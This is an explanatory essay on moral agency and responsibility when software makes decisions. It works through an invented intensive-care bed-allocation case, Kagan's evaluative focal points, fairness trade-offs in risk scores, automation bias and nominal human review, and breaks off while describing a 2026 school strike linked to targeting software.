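# Where moral decisions lie when machines decide: moral agency and responsibility

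## Moral agency, responsibility and three questions about location

Moral agency is the capacity to act in light of right and wrong and to answer for one's actions. Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and an action or outcome that makes praise or blame appropriate. Philosophers developed both ideas mostly by thinking about people who act for themselves. Software now makes many choices that people used to make. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) lists some typical outputs: a declined credit card application, a refusal of bail, a donor organ that goes to another patient. People who ask where the morality of such a decision lies may be asking quite different questions, which an invented case helps to distinguish.

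### A death in intensive care

A hospital has twelve intensive-care beds and, on most winter nights, more than twelve patients who could use one. Its management buys a program from a small company, whose developer built it from eight years of the hospital's records. The records show how ill each patient was on arrival, what treatment followed and who survived. The program scores patients by how much a bed would improve their chances of survival and assigns the beds in order of score. Management could have required the doctor on duty to approve each assignment, but approvals were slow, so it let assignments take effect at once and gave the doctor a button to overrule them.

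One night in January, a man comes in with a spreading infection. An important blood result is missing from his file because the laboratory is running late. In the old records, doctors had mostly skipped that test for patients who looked well, so patients with a missing result tended to recover. The program learned this pattern, though nobody programmed or noticed it. So the man gets a low score, and the last bed goes to a woman who, it later turns out, would have recovered on an ordinary ward. The doctor, who has nineteen other patients, glances at the list and doesn't change it. By morning the man is dead, and the hospital's own review concludes that he should have had the bed.

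### What to evaluate, who decided, who must answer

Someone who calls this wrong must first say what they are evaluating. It could be the assignment of that one bed, the general rule of ranking patients by score, management's choice to drop the approval step, the doctor's inattention, or a health service that gives a town twelve beds. The verdicts can differ. If the program saves nine more patients over the whole winter than the doctors would have saved by their own judgement, the policy of using it may be good even though this assignment was bad. Moral theories disagree about which kind of thing to evaluate first. The philosopher Shelly Kagan calls the candidates evaluative focal points.

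Who decided is a separate question. The program selected one patient over another, which is a decision only in a thin sense. The doctor could have overruled it but did not, and it is unclear whether that was a decision. Management decided that the program's output would stand unless somebody objected. The developer settled, perhaps without thinking about it, how the program would treat a blank in the file.

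Another question is who must answer for the death, to the man's family or to a court. The program may have made a wrong assignment for which management has to answer. Or the outcome may have been terrible even though everybody behaved reasonably. Anyone who argues "the program decided, so the program is responsible", or "the program decided, so nobody is", infers who must answer from who decided without justifying the inference.

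The phrase "the locus of morality" can refer to the thing being evaluated, the decision-maker, or the bearer of responsibility. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, uses "locus" in the third sense, which she finds is itself ambiguous. In a claim of the form "S is morally responsible for X in virtue of P", the locus might be S, the person, or P, the grounds for holding that person responsible. For example, "Management must answer, because it removed the approval step" gives both S and P. Without the reason, the managers would be entitled to ask why they must answer.

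### Agents and patients

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. The standard account ties acting to intention, although some philosophers think there is genuine agency without it. A moral agent is an agent whose conduct others can hold to moral standards and who can be answerable for it. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Most adults, including the man who died, are both.

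Infants and animals show why there are two terms. If the hospital refused a newborn a bed for no good reason, it would wrong the child, but no sensible person would blame the child for kicking a drip loose. In the National Humanities Center's *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), Tom Regan built a theory of animal rights on this difference. As Regan reads him, Kant held that only moral agents exist as ends in themselves, because only they can apply abstract, impartial moral principles to their decisions. Regan kept the Kantian idea of respect but extended it to every "subject-of-a-life", including those who lack the capacities for moral agency. (He reserves "moral patient" for beings who lack those capacities, though the term is commonly used to cover agents too.) Aristotle made the underlying observation much earlier. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, he allowed that children and animals act voluntarily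 but denied that they choose, since choice involves deliberation.

Writers disagree about how much a being must be capable of to count as a moral agent. Porter counts any being that can respond to moral reasons, which includes children, some animals and arguably corporations. To be morally *responsible*, in her view, an agent must also be able to control its actions in the light of reasons, understand what it is doing and foresee some of the consequences. Philosophers more often treat agency and responsibility as one idea, so that a moral agent is by definition someone who can be held accountable. Much of the apparent disagreement about animals, companies and machines comes from writers using the same term for different thresholds.

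Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that an organisation, such as the hospital, can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about the options and has control over which one it takes. Porter does not dispute that organisations can have this control, but she denies that they can form judgements. She argues that when a board votes that a risk is acceptable, the understanding belongs to its members, and crediting it to the organisation is only shorthand for talking about them. On her view, "the hospital must answer" has to mean that certain managers must, while on List and Pettit's it can mean that the hospital itself must.

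The same difficulty arises for the program. Some philosophers hold the instrument view, that a machine is a tool however complex it becomes, and others think a machine could qualify as a moral agent. The framework in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) assumes that an AI system cannot be morally or legally responsible for anything. Porter agrees about the systems of 2021 but thinks later ones might be responsible.

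A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns extracted from data, whereas older software followed rules written by people. Müller points out that the programmer does not really know which patterns such a system has used. A language model is a trained model that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, so it can answer questions, write and program. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal, for instance by searching patient files, messaging the wards and booking a bed. The word "agent" here implies nothing about moral agency. The hospital's program is a simple trained model and contains no language model.

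### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart classified the uses of "responsible" in 1968, and writers on AI still start from his list. *What's my role?* (2024) applies the list to safety-critical systems and distinguishes role, causal, legal and moral responsibility. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position. For example, the doctor in charge of a ward at night has role responsibility for it even if nothing goes wrong.

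To be causally responsible for something is just to be a cause of it. Events and objects can be causes, so the laboratory that was late, the blank in the file and the program are all causally responsible for the death, along with the developer, the managers and the doctor. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but it is doubtful that they are to blame. Porter thinks that moral responsibility requires some causal contribution, but that a small one is enough. Parents, for example, can be responsible for what their young child breaks. Blame also does not vary with the size of the contribution. We can therefore conclude very little about blame from the fact that the program was the last link in the chain.

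Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of moral responsibility, *attributability* and *accountability*. An action is attributable to a person when it comes from what they value and so shows something about them. If the doctor had left the man at the bottom of the list because she thought people like him were not worth a bed, that would reflect on her, whereas a tired glance does so less, if at all.

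*Answerability* is being open to a demand for one's reasons. Management can be asked why it dropped the approval step, and "approvals were slow" is an answer, though perhaps not a good enough one. A person can be answerable without having done anything wrong. Philosophers use the term differently. David Shoemaker treats answerability as a third form of responsibility, concerned with a person's judgements about what is worth doing, while Angela Smith uses the word for something closer to attributability, and Porter combines the two.

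Accountability means being open to blame or sanction. Watson thought it raises questions of fairness that attributability does not, because it exposes people to harsh treatment. Suppose brutal training made the doctor callous. Her conduct still reflects who she is, but Watson would allow that her history may be a reason to soften the blame. Attributionists such as T. M. Scanlon reject this. They argue that if the callousness is hers, that is enough for blame, however she acquired it.

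J. J. C. Smart held that the purpose of blame is to give people a motive to behave better in future. On that view, the hospital might have grounds to blame the doctor just because other doctors would then read the list more carefully. R. Jay Wallace objected that blame is directed at the person who did wrong, whereas Smart's account covers anyone the blaming might influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds the most damaging consequence, which is that a purely forward-looking theory could, in exceptional cases, support treating someone known to be innocent as blameworthy. This objection also counts against any proposal to name a culprit after an automated decision if the main reason is that someone ought to be named.

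Legal liability means having to pay compensation, obey a legal order or undergo punishment. A party can be liable even if it made no causal contribution, which *What's my role?* describes as vicarious responsibility. An employer, for example, may have to pay for an employee's negligence. A court could thus order the hospital to compensate the family without finding that any particular manager deserves blame.

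### Control and knowledge

Two conditions usually decide whether a person who helped cause a harm is morally responsible for it. The control condition requires that they had suitable control over what happened. The knowledge condition requires that they foresaw the harm or should have foreseen it.

Both go back to the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle observed that people praise and blame voluntary actions and pardon involuntary ones. He counted an action as involuntary if it happens under compulsion or because of ignorance. An action is compelled, in his sense, only if its cause lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. A captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm is not compelled, because he chooses to do it, even though he would never do it in calm weather. The doctor with nineteen other patients is more like the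 captain than the man in the wind, so the pressure she was under may earn her some sympathy without removing all her responsibility.

For Aristotle, ignorance excuses only when it concerns the particular circumstances, as with a man who meant only to show how a catapult worked and let it go off. Not knowing right from wrong is no excuse, and neither is ignorance that is one's own fault. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed when drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober. He also remarks that a person who has let go of a stone cannot call it back, yet it was in their power to throw it. Philosophers now use the term "tracing" for the idea that a person can be responsible for a later outcome because of an earlier choice they controlled. Although management could do nothing about the last bed at three in the morning, it had complete freedom over the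 approval step some months before.

Both conditions need qualification. Control need not be total, since nobody has total control, or direct, since people often act through instruments and institutions. Philosophers long took control to require the ability to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this in 1969 with a story in which Jones is considering an action and Black will interfere with his thinking if he shows signs of backing out. Jones goes ahead by himself and Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded that control depends on whether the action came from the person's own way of making decisions, and whether that process was responsive to reasons, meaning that it could recognise good reasons and would have led to a different action if the reasons had been different. If a nurse's warning about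 the missing result would have made the doctor press the button, the doctor had this kind of control when she left the list alone, but she would not have had it under hypnosis.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with the example of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John might need to be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and some alternative. If he mistook the button for a light switch, he was unaware of what he was doing and probably has an excuse. But if he did not bother to read a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is itself blameworthy and excuses him little or not at all.

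Whether the developer is responsible depends partly on the details of this condition. Some philosophers require a person to have foreseen the specific kind of harm that occurred. By that standard the developer is not responsible, since nobody imagined that a late blood test would push a dying man down the list. Others think it enough to have foreseen harm of a general sort, and any competent developer knows that a program built from old records will misjudge some patients. Philosophers also disagree about when people are to blame for their ignorance. Michael Zimmerman argues that they are to blame only if the ignorance began with something they did while aware that it was wrong. Few developers who skip a check think they are doing wrong, so his standard would excuse many of them. His opponents reply that people are to blame for their ignorance if they could have found out.

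Porter also distinguishes people who are excused from beings that are exempt. An adult who lacked control or knowledge on a particular occasion is excused for that occasion. An infant is exempt because it lacks the capacities that would make blame appropriate. If the hospital's program is exempt like an infant, and the developer, the managers and the doctor are all excused, nobody is morally responsible for the man's death, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

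## Kagan's account of what moral theories evaluate

Even if everyone who contributed to the man's death has an excuse, something about the way he lost the bed may have been wrong. Kagan gave a general account of how moral theories determine what to evaluate in *The Structure of Normative Ethics* (1992) and returned to the subject in *Evaluative Focal Points* (2000).

In the 1992 essay, Kagan thinks that utilitarianism, contractarianism and virtue theory answer different questions, so somebody could in principle accept all three. Roughly, utilitarians think that only people's well-being matters in the end, contractarians derive morality from an agreement that rational people would make, and virtue theorists start from good character. Kagan opens by complaining that textbooks tend to give each theory its own chapter, as if a reader had to choose between them. To show that the theories answer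 different questions, he divides a moral theory into normative factors, a foundational device and an evaluative focal point.

### Factors, devices and focal points

Normative factors are the features that make an act right or wrong. In Kagan's example, a rescuer has to row out to someone who is drowning. The rescue would save a life, which counts in its favour. If the only boat belongs to somebody else, the rescuer must steal it, which counts against the rescue. If the person drowning is the rescuer's wife, he owes her more than he would owe a stranger. For Kagan, such factors make the rescue right or wrong even if the rescuer doesn't think about them.

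Kagan sorts the plausible factors into four groups. *Results* are how good the outcome is overall. Philosophers disagree about whether to measure this by total or average well-being, whether equality matters, and whether beauty or knowledge adds anything. *Constraints* rule out some acts even when the results would be good. Most people think it wrong to kill one innocent person to save two, though many would accept it if the alternative were nuclear war. *Special obligations* come from a person's own history and position, such as having made a promise or having an infant daughter. Kagan also includes in this group the strong duty to rescue a particular person in front of you, which many people feel even when the same effort would do more good elsewhere. *Options* are permissions to do less than the most good when doing more would require a large sacrifice from the agent. A man may spend his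 income on his family instead of famine relief, but he may not kill to get them that income.

A consequentialist about factors thinks that only results count in their own right. A deontologist also gives direct weight to constraints or special obligations.

A foundational device explains why some factors belong on the list and others do not. Contractarians hold that the correct rules are the ones rational bargainers would choose. Egoists appeal to the agent's own interests, and other philosophers appeal to the preferences of an ideal observer who knows everything relevant and cares impartially about everyone. Two people can agree about every factor and still disagree about the device. According to Kagan, a device becomes more credible if it yields factors we already accept, and it also makes those factors more credible.

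The device also needs something to work on. The bargainers could consider single acts or general rules, for instance. Such targets are Kagan's evaluative focal points (the phrase "locus of morality" does not occur in the 1992 essay), and he lists acts, rules, motives, character traits, institutions, norms and intentions. He admits that the list is open-ended and that he is unsure how to organise it. The primary focal point of a theory is whatever its supporters evaluate directly. They then evaluate other things by way of it. The choice between acts and rules arises for every device he discusses:

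| Device | Acts as primary focal point | Rules as primary focal point |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | An act is right if no available alternative has better results | An act is right if it conforms to the rules with the best results |
| Egoism | An act is right if it best serves the agent's interests | An act is right if it conforms to the rules that it would best serve the agent to follow |
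| Contractarianism | An act is right if the bargainers could agree to it | An act is right if it conforms to the rules the bargainers would choose |
| Ideal observer theory | An act is right if the observer would favour it | An act is right if it conforms to the rules the observer would favour |

### How the choice changes the verdict

Suppose that killing one patient would save two others. An act consequentialist compares the outcomes and must approve of the killing if it has no other effects. A rule consequentialist asks which rules would do the most good if people generally adopted them. A rule that let doctors kill in such cases might make people afraid of hospitals, so the best rules probably forbid it, which would make the killing wrong even when it saves more lives than it takes. Both theorists believe that moral justification comes from promoting the good, but the rule consequentialist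 also accepts a constraint against killing. Kagan points out that this makes the rule consequentialist a consequentialist about foundations and a deontologist about factors.

Critics have long objected that the best rule is "do whatever has the best results", so rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism. Kagan leaves the objection open and suggests asking whether the same collapse threatens the rule versions of egoism and contractarianism. The collapse is not inevitable for consequentialists. Ord (2008), in *How To Be a Consequentialist About Everything*, defines the best rules as those whose widespread adoption would lead to the best outcome. People who adopted "do whatever has the best results" would often misjudge the results, so adopting a different rule could lead to a better outcome.

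Laying out the theories this way also reveals some that philosophers had mostly overlooked, such as rule egoism. Egoism is usually a theory about acts, and an unattractive one, since it would oblige a shopkeeper to short-change a tourist whenever it was safe to do so. A rule egoist asks instead which rules the shopkeeper would benefit from living by. These may well include honesty, so Kagan finds this version much more promising.

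Kagan reads virtue theory as a claim about focal points, with virtues coming first and acts and rules after. Someone could then hold that only results count, that this is so because rational bargainers would agree to it, and that the bargainers should assess character. Kagan concedes that such combinations may fail once someone works out the details. The theories are also compatible only if we read each one narrowly, as a claim about just one of factors, foundations or focal points. Many utilitarians have intended to make claims about all three, and they do disagree with virtue theorists.

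### Evaluating everything directly

One can evaluate acts, rules, motives and other focal points each in its own right, without making any of them primary. Kagan calls theories that do this "direct". A strict act consequentialist judges a rule by the acts it leads people to perform, while a direct consequentialist judges it by the results of the rule itself. Kagan suspects that many self-described act consequentialists hold the direct view without having noticed the difference.

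By 2000 Kagan was defending direct consequentialism himself, and in a passage that Ord quotes he extended it to atoms, the weather, sewer systems and suns. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defended a similar position, which they called global consequentialism, in the same volume. Derek Parfit had already included the climate and the colour of our eyes among the things consequentialism covers.

Kagan noted, however, that a rule has results only when people do something with it, such as teach, accept, mock or break it. Ord goes further and argues that we should always specify the role in which we are evaluating a thing. For example, the best climate for Oxford need not be the best for Madagascar, and the best motives for Jane to have may differ from the best ones for her to aspire to.

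Philosophers also differ over vocabulary. Pettit and Smith speak of the *right* motives and the *right* rules. Parfit reserves "ought" for acts and speaks only of the *best* climate, and Ord thinks Kagan probably agrees with Parfit. In the purest form of global consequentialism, as Elliott Thornley (2022) describes it, eye colours and constellations are right or wrong just as acts are, whereas moderate versions extend these terms only to things like motives and decision procedures. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *The Parity Thesis* (2010), denies that "ought" applies to an eye colour in the way it applies to an act. That seems correct, because a harsh climate is bad for the people who live in it but has not neglected a duty. Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, doubts whether the global theory improves on ranking everything as better or worse.

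### Jack at Chartres

In *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976), Robert Adams described a difficulty for direct theories, long before they were called that. His main example is an art lover called Jack, who is visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. Jack meant to stay for the morning but stays all day, so he will miss his dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and have trouble finding a room. He is now looking at carvings on the choir screen that he does not enjoy very much and will not remember well. He knows he would be happier on balance if he skipped them, but he wants to see everything more than he wants to maximise happiness.

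Jack is acting wrongly by act-utilitarian standards. But a visitor who kept asking whether each half-hour was worth it would probably have enjoyed the whole cathedral less, and that loss could easily be greater than the harm done by a late night. So Jack may have the best motive available to him, even though it leads him to do the wrong thing. His enjoyment does not justify his staying, because his enthusiasm produces both the enjoyment and the time at the choir screen, and the time there does not produce the enjoyment.

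Some philosophers find a contradiction here. If Jack ought to have the best motive and ought to perform the best act, then he ought to do both. But "ought" implies "can", and he cannot do both. Adams was more worried about what he called moral seriousness. Anyone who applies both standards must conclude that it is often better not even to try to do what one ought to do, which makes it hard to see why "ought" should carry any special weight. He preferred to limit the demands of act utilitarianism, so that an act is a duty only if the most useful kind of conscience would demand it. Such a conscience would object to shoplifting but not to wasting half an hour in a cathedral.

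*When a Free Act Costs a Motive* (McDougal, 2022) offers a consequentialist reply. If Jack's motives do not determine what he does, he could have kept his enthusiasm and still left on time, so the failure is his and not the theory's. If they do determine it, he could have left only if he had had different motives. The bad effects of having those motives then count as part of the outcome of leaving, and once we include them, leaving was not the best act. Unlike earlier defenses, McDougal's reply does not need the claim that Jack was unable to leave, which is hard to believe of someone who can walk out of the door whenever he likes.

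This removes the contradiction, but McDougal has to count against leaving a harm that leaving does not cause. That harm must also exist at the time, and by the afternoon Jack has already enjoyed the best of the cathedral, so a brief fit of prudence would spoil very little. McDougal therefore adds a travelling companion who would be upset by even a moment of calculation. Without the companion there may be no such harm, although in that case, if Jack could become prudent for just long enough to leave, the best motives would include the change and he would face no conflict.

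The worry about seriousness is harder to answer. McDougal observes that Jack could want to take photographs and still respect a ban on cameras, so wanting to do something wrong does not show that a person takes morality lightly. But at the choir screen Jack knowingly acts on his desire, and the theory approves of that desire. A consequentialist would do better to stop calling this wrong. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) distinguishes the option that does the most good from the option that is obligatory, and allows that the best option is not obligatory if it is too burdensome for others to blame the agent for declining it. With a distinction like this, Jack has done slightly less than the best without violating a duty, which is close to what Adams recommended.

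Chappell has a different objection to evaluating motives by their results. In *Adams' Critique of Global Consequentialism* (2020), he imagines a demon who will destroy the world unless you take a pill that makes you as vicious as he is. A good person would take it. Their new motives would be contemptible, but also extremely useful, since having them saves the world. A direct consequentialist can accept all of this and say that the theory is only about which motives are best to have, but then it leaves out what people usually mean by a good motive. Brian McElwee, in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism* (2020), concludes that consequentialism should only be a theory of how to act, and Chappell (2024), in *Consequentialism*, also looks beyond consequences to explain the rest of moral life.

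### Chappell's objection to Kagan

In *What Global Consequentialism Isn't* (2009), Chappell attacked Kagan's argument that strict act consequentialism is unstable. On this form of consequentialism, we should evaluate acts by their results and rules by the acts they produce. Counting right acts would be a poor way to rate a rule, because one disastrous act can outweigh a handful of mildly harmful ones. So the act consequentialist has to weight the acts by how much good they do. But then, Kagan argues, the rightness of the acts no longer matters, and we are simply evaluating the rule by its results, as a direct consequentialist does.

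Chappell replies that a rule can have results that don't come from the acts it produces. Suppose a demon threatens death and destruction unless we all internalise some arbitrary rule of spelling, and does not care how we behave afterwards. Internalising the rule would have wonderful results, but hardly any would come from acts of spelling. A direct consequentialist would therefore rate the rule very highly, while someone who rated it only by the acts it produced would see nothing special in it. The two evaluations differ, so the first theory does not turn into the second.

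This objection to Kagan's argument succeeds. It needs only one possible case, and the case does not have to involve demons. Patients who know that a program is ranking them may lie awake worrying, and the rule causes their distress even if every bed goes to the same patient as it would have otherwise. Adams had made a similar point about Jeremy Bentham, who rated motives by the intentions they lead to. That method is accurate only if motives have no other effects. Kagan's conclusion still holds, though. Chappell agrees that strict act consequentialism is the worse theory, because it misses the value of the spelling rule. But he has shown that Kagan needed to argue against it as a rival and could not dismiss it as the direct view in disguise.

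### The hospital case by focal point

Kagan's essay does not discuss machines, so applying his scheme to the intensive-care case extends it, and he might not accept every step.

The assignment of the last bed turned out badly, but Pettit thinks the proper standard is the results one could rationally expect at the time. Applying that standard depends heavily on whose information we use. The program had a blank in a file, while someone at the bedside could have seen that the blank meant the laboratory was slow, not that the patient was healthy. The score also reflects only part of one of Kagan's four factors. If the doctor had promised the man a bed, a deontologist would count the promise, but the program would have no way to include it.

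It is unclear what the decision rule was. Management thought it was buying the rule "give the bed to whoever would benefit most". The program followed a more complicated rule, which included treating a missing blood result as a sign of health. To judge whether the assignment was right, a rule consequentialist has to say which rule it should have conformed to. It violated the rule about benefit but conformed to "follow the program's score unless the doctor objects". If this second rule was the best available, the assignment was right even though it killed the man. Kagan's remark about what people do with rules also applies, since a ranking printed for a doctor to consider has different results from one that takes effect automatically.

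A better survival rate over the winter would be strong evidence for the policy of using the program, but not conclusive evidence, because a consequentialist has to compare the policy with every alternative, including one in which the program runs but a doctor must approve any assignment that involves a missing result. Portmore (2014), in *Foundational Consequentialism and Its Primary Evaluative Focal Point*, uses a standard example to discuss a problem that arises in evaluating such alternatives. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, and it would be best if he accepted the invitation and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will never write it, which would be worse than declining. So it seems that he ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought to decline.

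The hospital's managers were in a similar position. The best plan may have been automatic assignment with a doctor checking the list carefully. If doctors with nineteen other patients don't check lists carefully, the slow approvals may have been better. So whether the policy was right depends on whether we take the doctor's inattention as given. She may find it hard to change at three in the morning, but the managers can't treat it as fixed if they also decide how many patients she has.

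The motives were mostly decent. Management wanted sick people to get beds faster, and the doctor was trying to look after everybody. If her habit of trusting the list gives her more time for her other patients, and more of them live as a result, a direct consequentialist would call it a good habit. Chappell's demon illustrates that a useful disposition is not always admirable, and a virtue theorist would ask whether a conscientious doctor would have looked twice at a very ill man near the bottom of the list.

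If motives are chiefly wants and desires that tend to give rise to actions, as Adams holds, the program has none to evaluate. On motive consequentialism, as Kagan defines it, an act is right if a person with the best motives would perform it. We can still apply that test to the program's output without supposing that the program wants anything, and we can also ask what a virtuous doctor would have done with the bed. But we cannot ask whether the program acted for the right reasons. Chappell suggests that a person acts for the right reasons when the reasons that move them are the ones that make the act worth doing, and no reasons move the program in this sense. We therefore cannot credit it with kindness for its good assignments or call it callous for its bad ones.

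Pettit's theory implies a further loss from automation. He thinks the consequences of an act include goods that depend on the attitude behind it, such as the love I give you when I act out of loving care. When a doctor gives a patient a bed because she cares about him, he receives her care as well as the bed, whereas a program without attitudes can provide only the bed. If Pettit is right, automation removes this good even when the same patients get beds, although most would presumably give it up for a better chance of survival.

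A direct consequentialist can still call the program good or bad, just as Kagan would with a sewer system. But if Chappell is right about eye colours, it is more doubtful whether we can say that the program *ought* to have given the man the bed. That claim may just mean that it would have been better if he had got the bed. Or it may mean that a person ought to have built or supervised the program differently. Even then, Kagan's scheme only identifies what we are evaluating. A developer who ought to have handled the blank differently might still have an excuse.

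## How decisions pass from people to software

Delegation means giving another person or a system the task of deciding within set limits. The hospital delegated bed assignments to a program, but nobody there handed over the whole decision at once. The developer and the managers had settled much of it months before the man arrived.

### What each stage settles

Developers choose the data a system learns from and its objective, the quantity it should predict or maximise. Susienka (2026) points out in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that in making these choices they decide what counts as success and which errors are acceptable. The hospital's program considers only chances of survival, so saving a woman of ninety who has a year to live counts as much as saving a man of twenty. Scoring patients by years of life gained would have favoured the young. The developer may not have noticed making this choice,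 which doctors and philosophers have argued about for decades.

Developers also have to choose a definition of fairness. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. Susienka reports that it more often wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend, and more often underestimated the risk from white defendants. Equivant, which owns COMPAS, rejects many of the criticisms, and Susienka thinks much depends on the definition of fairness.

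Suppose a program labels people high risk or low risk. In each of two groups, 60% of the people labelled high risk go on to reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low risk, so the label means the same thing in both. In group A, the program labels 50 people out of 100 high risk, including 20 of the 60 who never reoffend. In group B, it labels 20 out of 100 high risk, including 8 of the 72 who never reoffend. Someone who never reoffends is therefore three times as likely to be labelled high risk in group A as in group B (33% against 11%). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program raises some false alarms, no developer can equalise both the meaning of the label and the rate of false alarms, and more data would not help with choosing between them. Susienka adds that the more widespread an injustice is, the more likely a model is to learn it from the records.

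The organisation that deploys the system, rather than its developer, decides how to use the scores and sets the threshold for acting on them. A bank, for example, might use a program to estimate the probability *p* that an applicant will default. If a repaid loan earns the bank £1,000 and a default costs it £9,000, the average return on a loan is (1 − *p*) × 1,000 − *p* × 9,000 = 1,000 − 10,000*p* pounds, which is positive only if *p* is below 10%. The bank will therefore reject an applicant with a 12% chance of default, although 88 out of 100 such applicants would repay. A charity that also counted the harm of a refusal might lend to the same applicant on the same score. Organisations can also change how a system is used. Susienka notes that COMPAS was not meant to be used on its own, but in practice it frequently has been.

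An operator reviews the software's outputs and decides which to accept. For example, a doctor reviewing how software assigns patients to twelve beds can overrule an assignment, but she cannot change the software's objective or add a bed. To learn anything about a patient that is not on the list, she has to walk over to him.

Only the system's output concerns a particular person. The developer and the managers made choices about kinds of people, such as patients with a given score, and such choices can have effects nobody wanted. By February 2024, for example, Google had added hidden instructions to its Gemini image generator so that it would show a range of people and avoid stereotypes. When asked for German soldiers in 1943 uniforms, it produced a racially diverse group. Google's engineers had built in that value deliberately but did not foresee this result. At the hospital, nobody had even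 chosen the rule about blanks.

### How much of the moral work a machine does

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished four levels of ethical agent, which Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, summarise.

| Level | What qualifies something for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its use has moral effects, whatever its design | An assembly-line robot that costs a worker their job |
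| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in safety or reliability but no explicit ethics | An aircraft autopilot |
| Explicit ethical agent | It uses ethical premises in reaching its decisions | A care robot that weighs a patient's privacy against the risk of a fall |
| Full ethical agent | It makes explicit moral judgements and can justify them | An adult human |

The hospital's program is at most an implicit ethical agent. Its developer wanted it to save lives, but the program contains no premise about what a patient deserves. A machine's level of ethical agency is also a poor guide to how much is at stake. An implicit agent that assigns intensive-care beds affects more lives than an explicit one that works out how often to remind someone to take their pills.

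Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that it is debatable whether an autopilot is an agent at all. These objections hardly matter for assembly-line robots and autopilots, which could just as well be called "machines". They matter more for full ethical agents, because philosophers disagree about what a machine would need to be one.

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen rated machines by their autonomy and their sensitivity to moral considerations. A machine that is low on both has *operational morality*, meaning that its designers and users have thought about the situations it will meet and built their own values into it, as with a gun that has a childproof safety catch. A machine has *functional morality* if it can itself detect some morally relevant features of a situation and adjust its behavior. A machine can have much autonomy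 and little sensitivity, or the reverse. An autopilot flies for hours without help but responds to little beyond safety and comfort, whereas a program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas may detect many morally relevant features but take no action by itself.

Operational morality is limited by what the designers foresee. When management dropped the approval step, it gave the program more autonomy without making it more sensitive to moral considerations. After that, any situation the developer had failed to consider could determine who got a bed unless a busy doctor happened to notice.

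### When human review is nominal

Organisations usually respond to this danger by having a person check the outputs, but that person needs enough time. An operator who must approve 1,000 cases in an eight-hour shift has 28.8 seconds for each, even without breaks. If a proper check takes five minutes, one operator can check 96 cases in a shift, so the organisation needs eleven people to check all 1,000.

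The operator could concentrate on doubtful cases. If the software marks 50 of the 1,000 as doubtful and the operator spends five minutes on each, 14.5 seconds remain for each of the others. This is sensible if the software marks the right cases. But the program was wrong about the man because of a pattern that nobody had noticed, so nobody would have told it to mark patients like him.

An operator who approves all of the software's decisions without reading them can still have an excellent record. If the software is right 99 times out of 100, an operator who approves 1,000 decisions will be wrong on about ten. Those errors can come at any point in the day and look just like the correct decisions.

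More time may help less than one would hope, because people defer to automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%, so expertise protected them only partly. Klingbeil and colleagues, in *Trust and Reliance on AI* (2024), found that people followed advice labelled as AI even when it contradicted the information in front of them, and that some of the resulting harm fell on other people. In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute found that volunteers who had help from a biased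 system in a simulated diagnosis task went on making its mistakes after they stopped using it. People in experiments know that no patient depends on them, so they may be less careful than they would be at work, but they also rarely have many other patients to attend to, which may make them more careful.

Susienka expects overrides to be rare because of incentives as well as psychology. Organisations buy the software to save time, and overriding it takes time. An operator who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong also has to defend that choice alone, while one who follows it can say they relied on the software. Susienka quotes a 2019 report for the Council of Europe in which the legal scholar Karen Yeung warned that such operators may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

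For real review, the operator therefore needs not only a button to press but also time, some information that did not come from the software, and an employer who will not punish her for slowing things down. If she would approve a case whatever the file contained, her approval is not responsive to reasons, in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, and she has much less control over the outcome than her job title suggests.

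### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of children at 120, and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) puts it at 123 or more. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings.

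US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, was using the Maven Smart System. This software, from the company Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff choose targets and coordinate attacks. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

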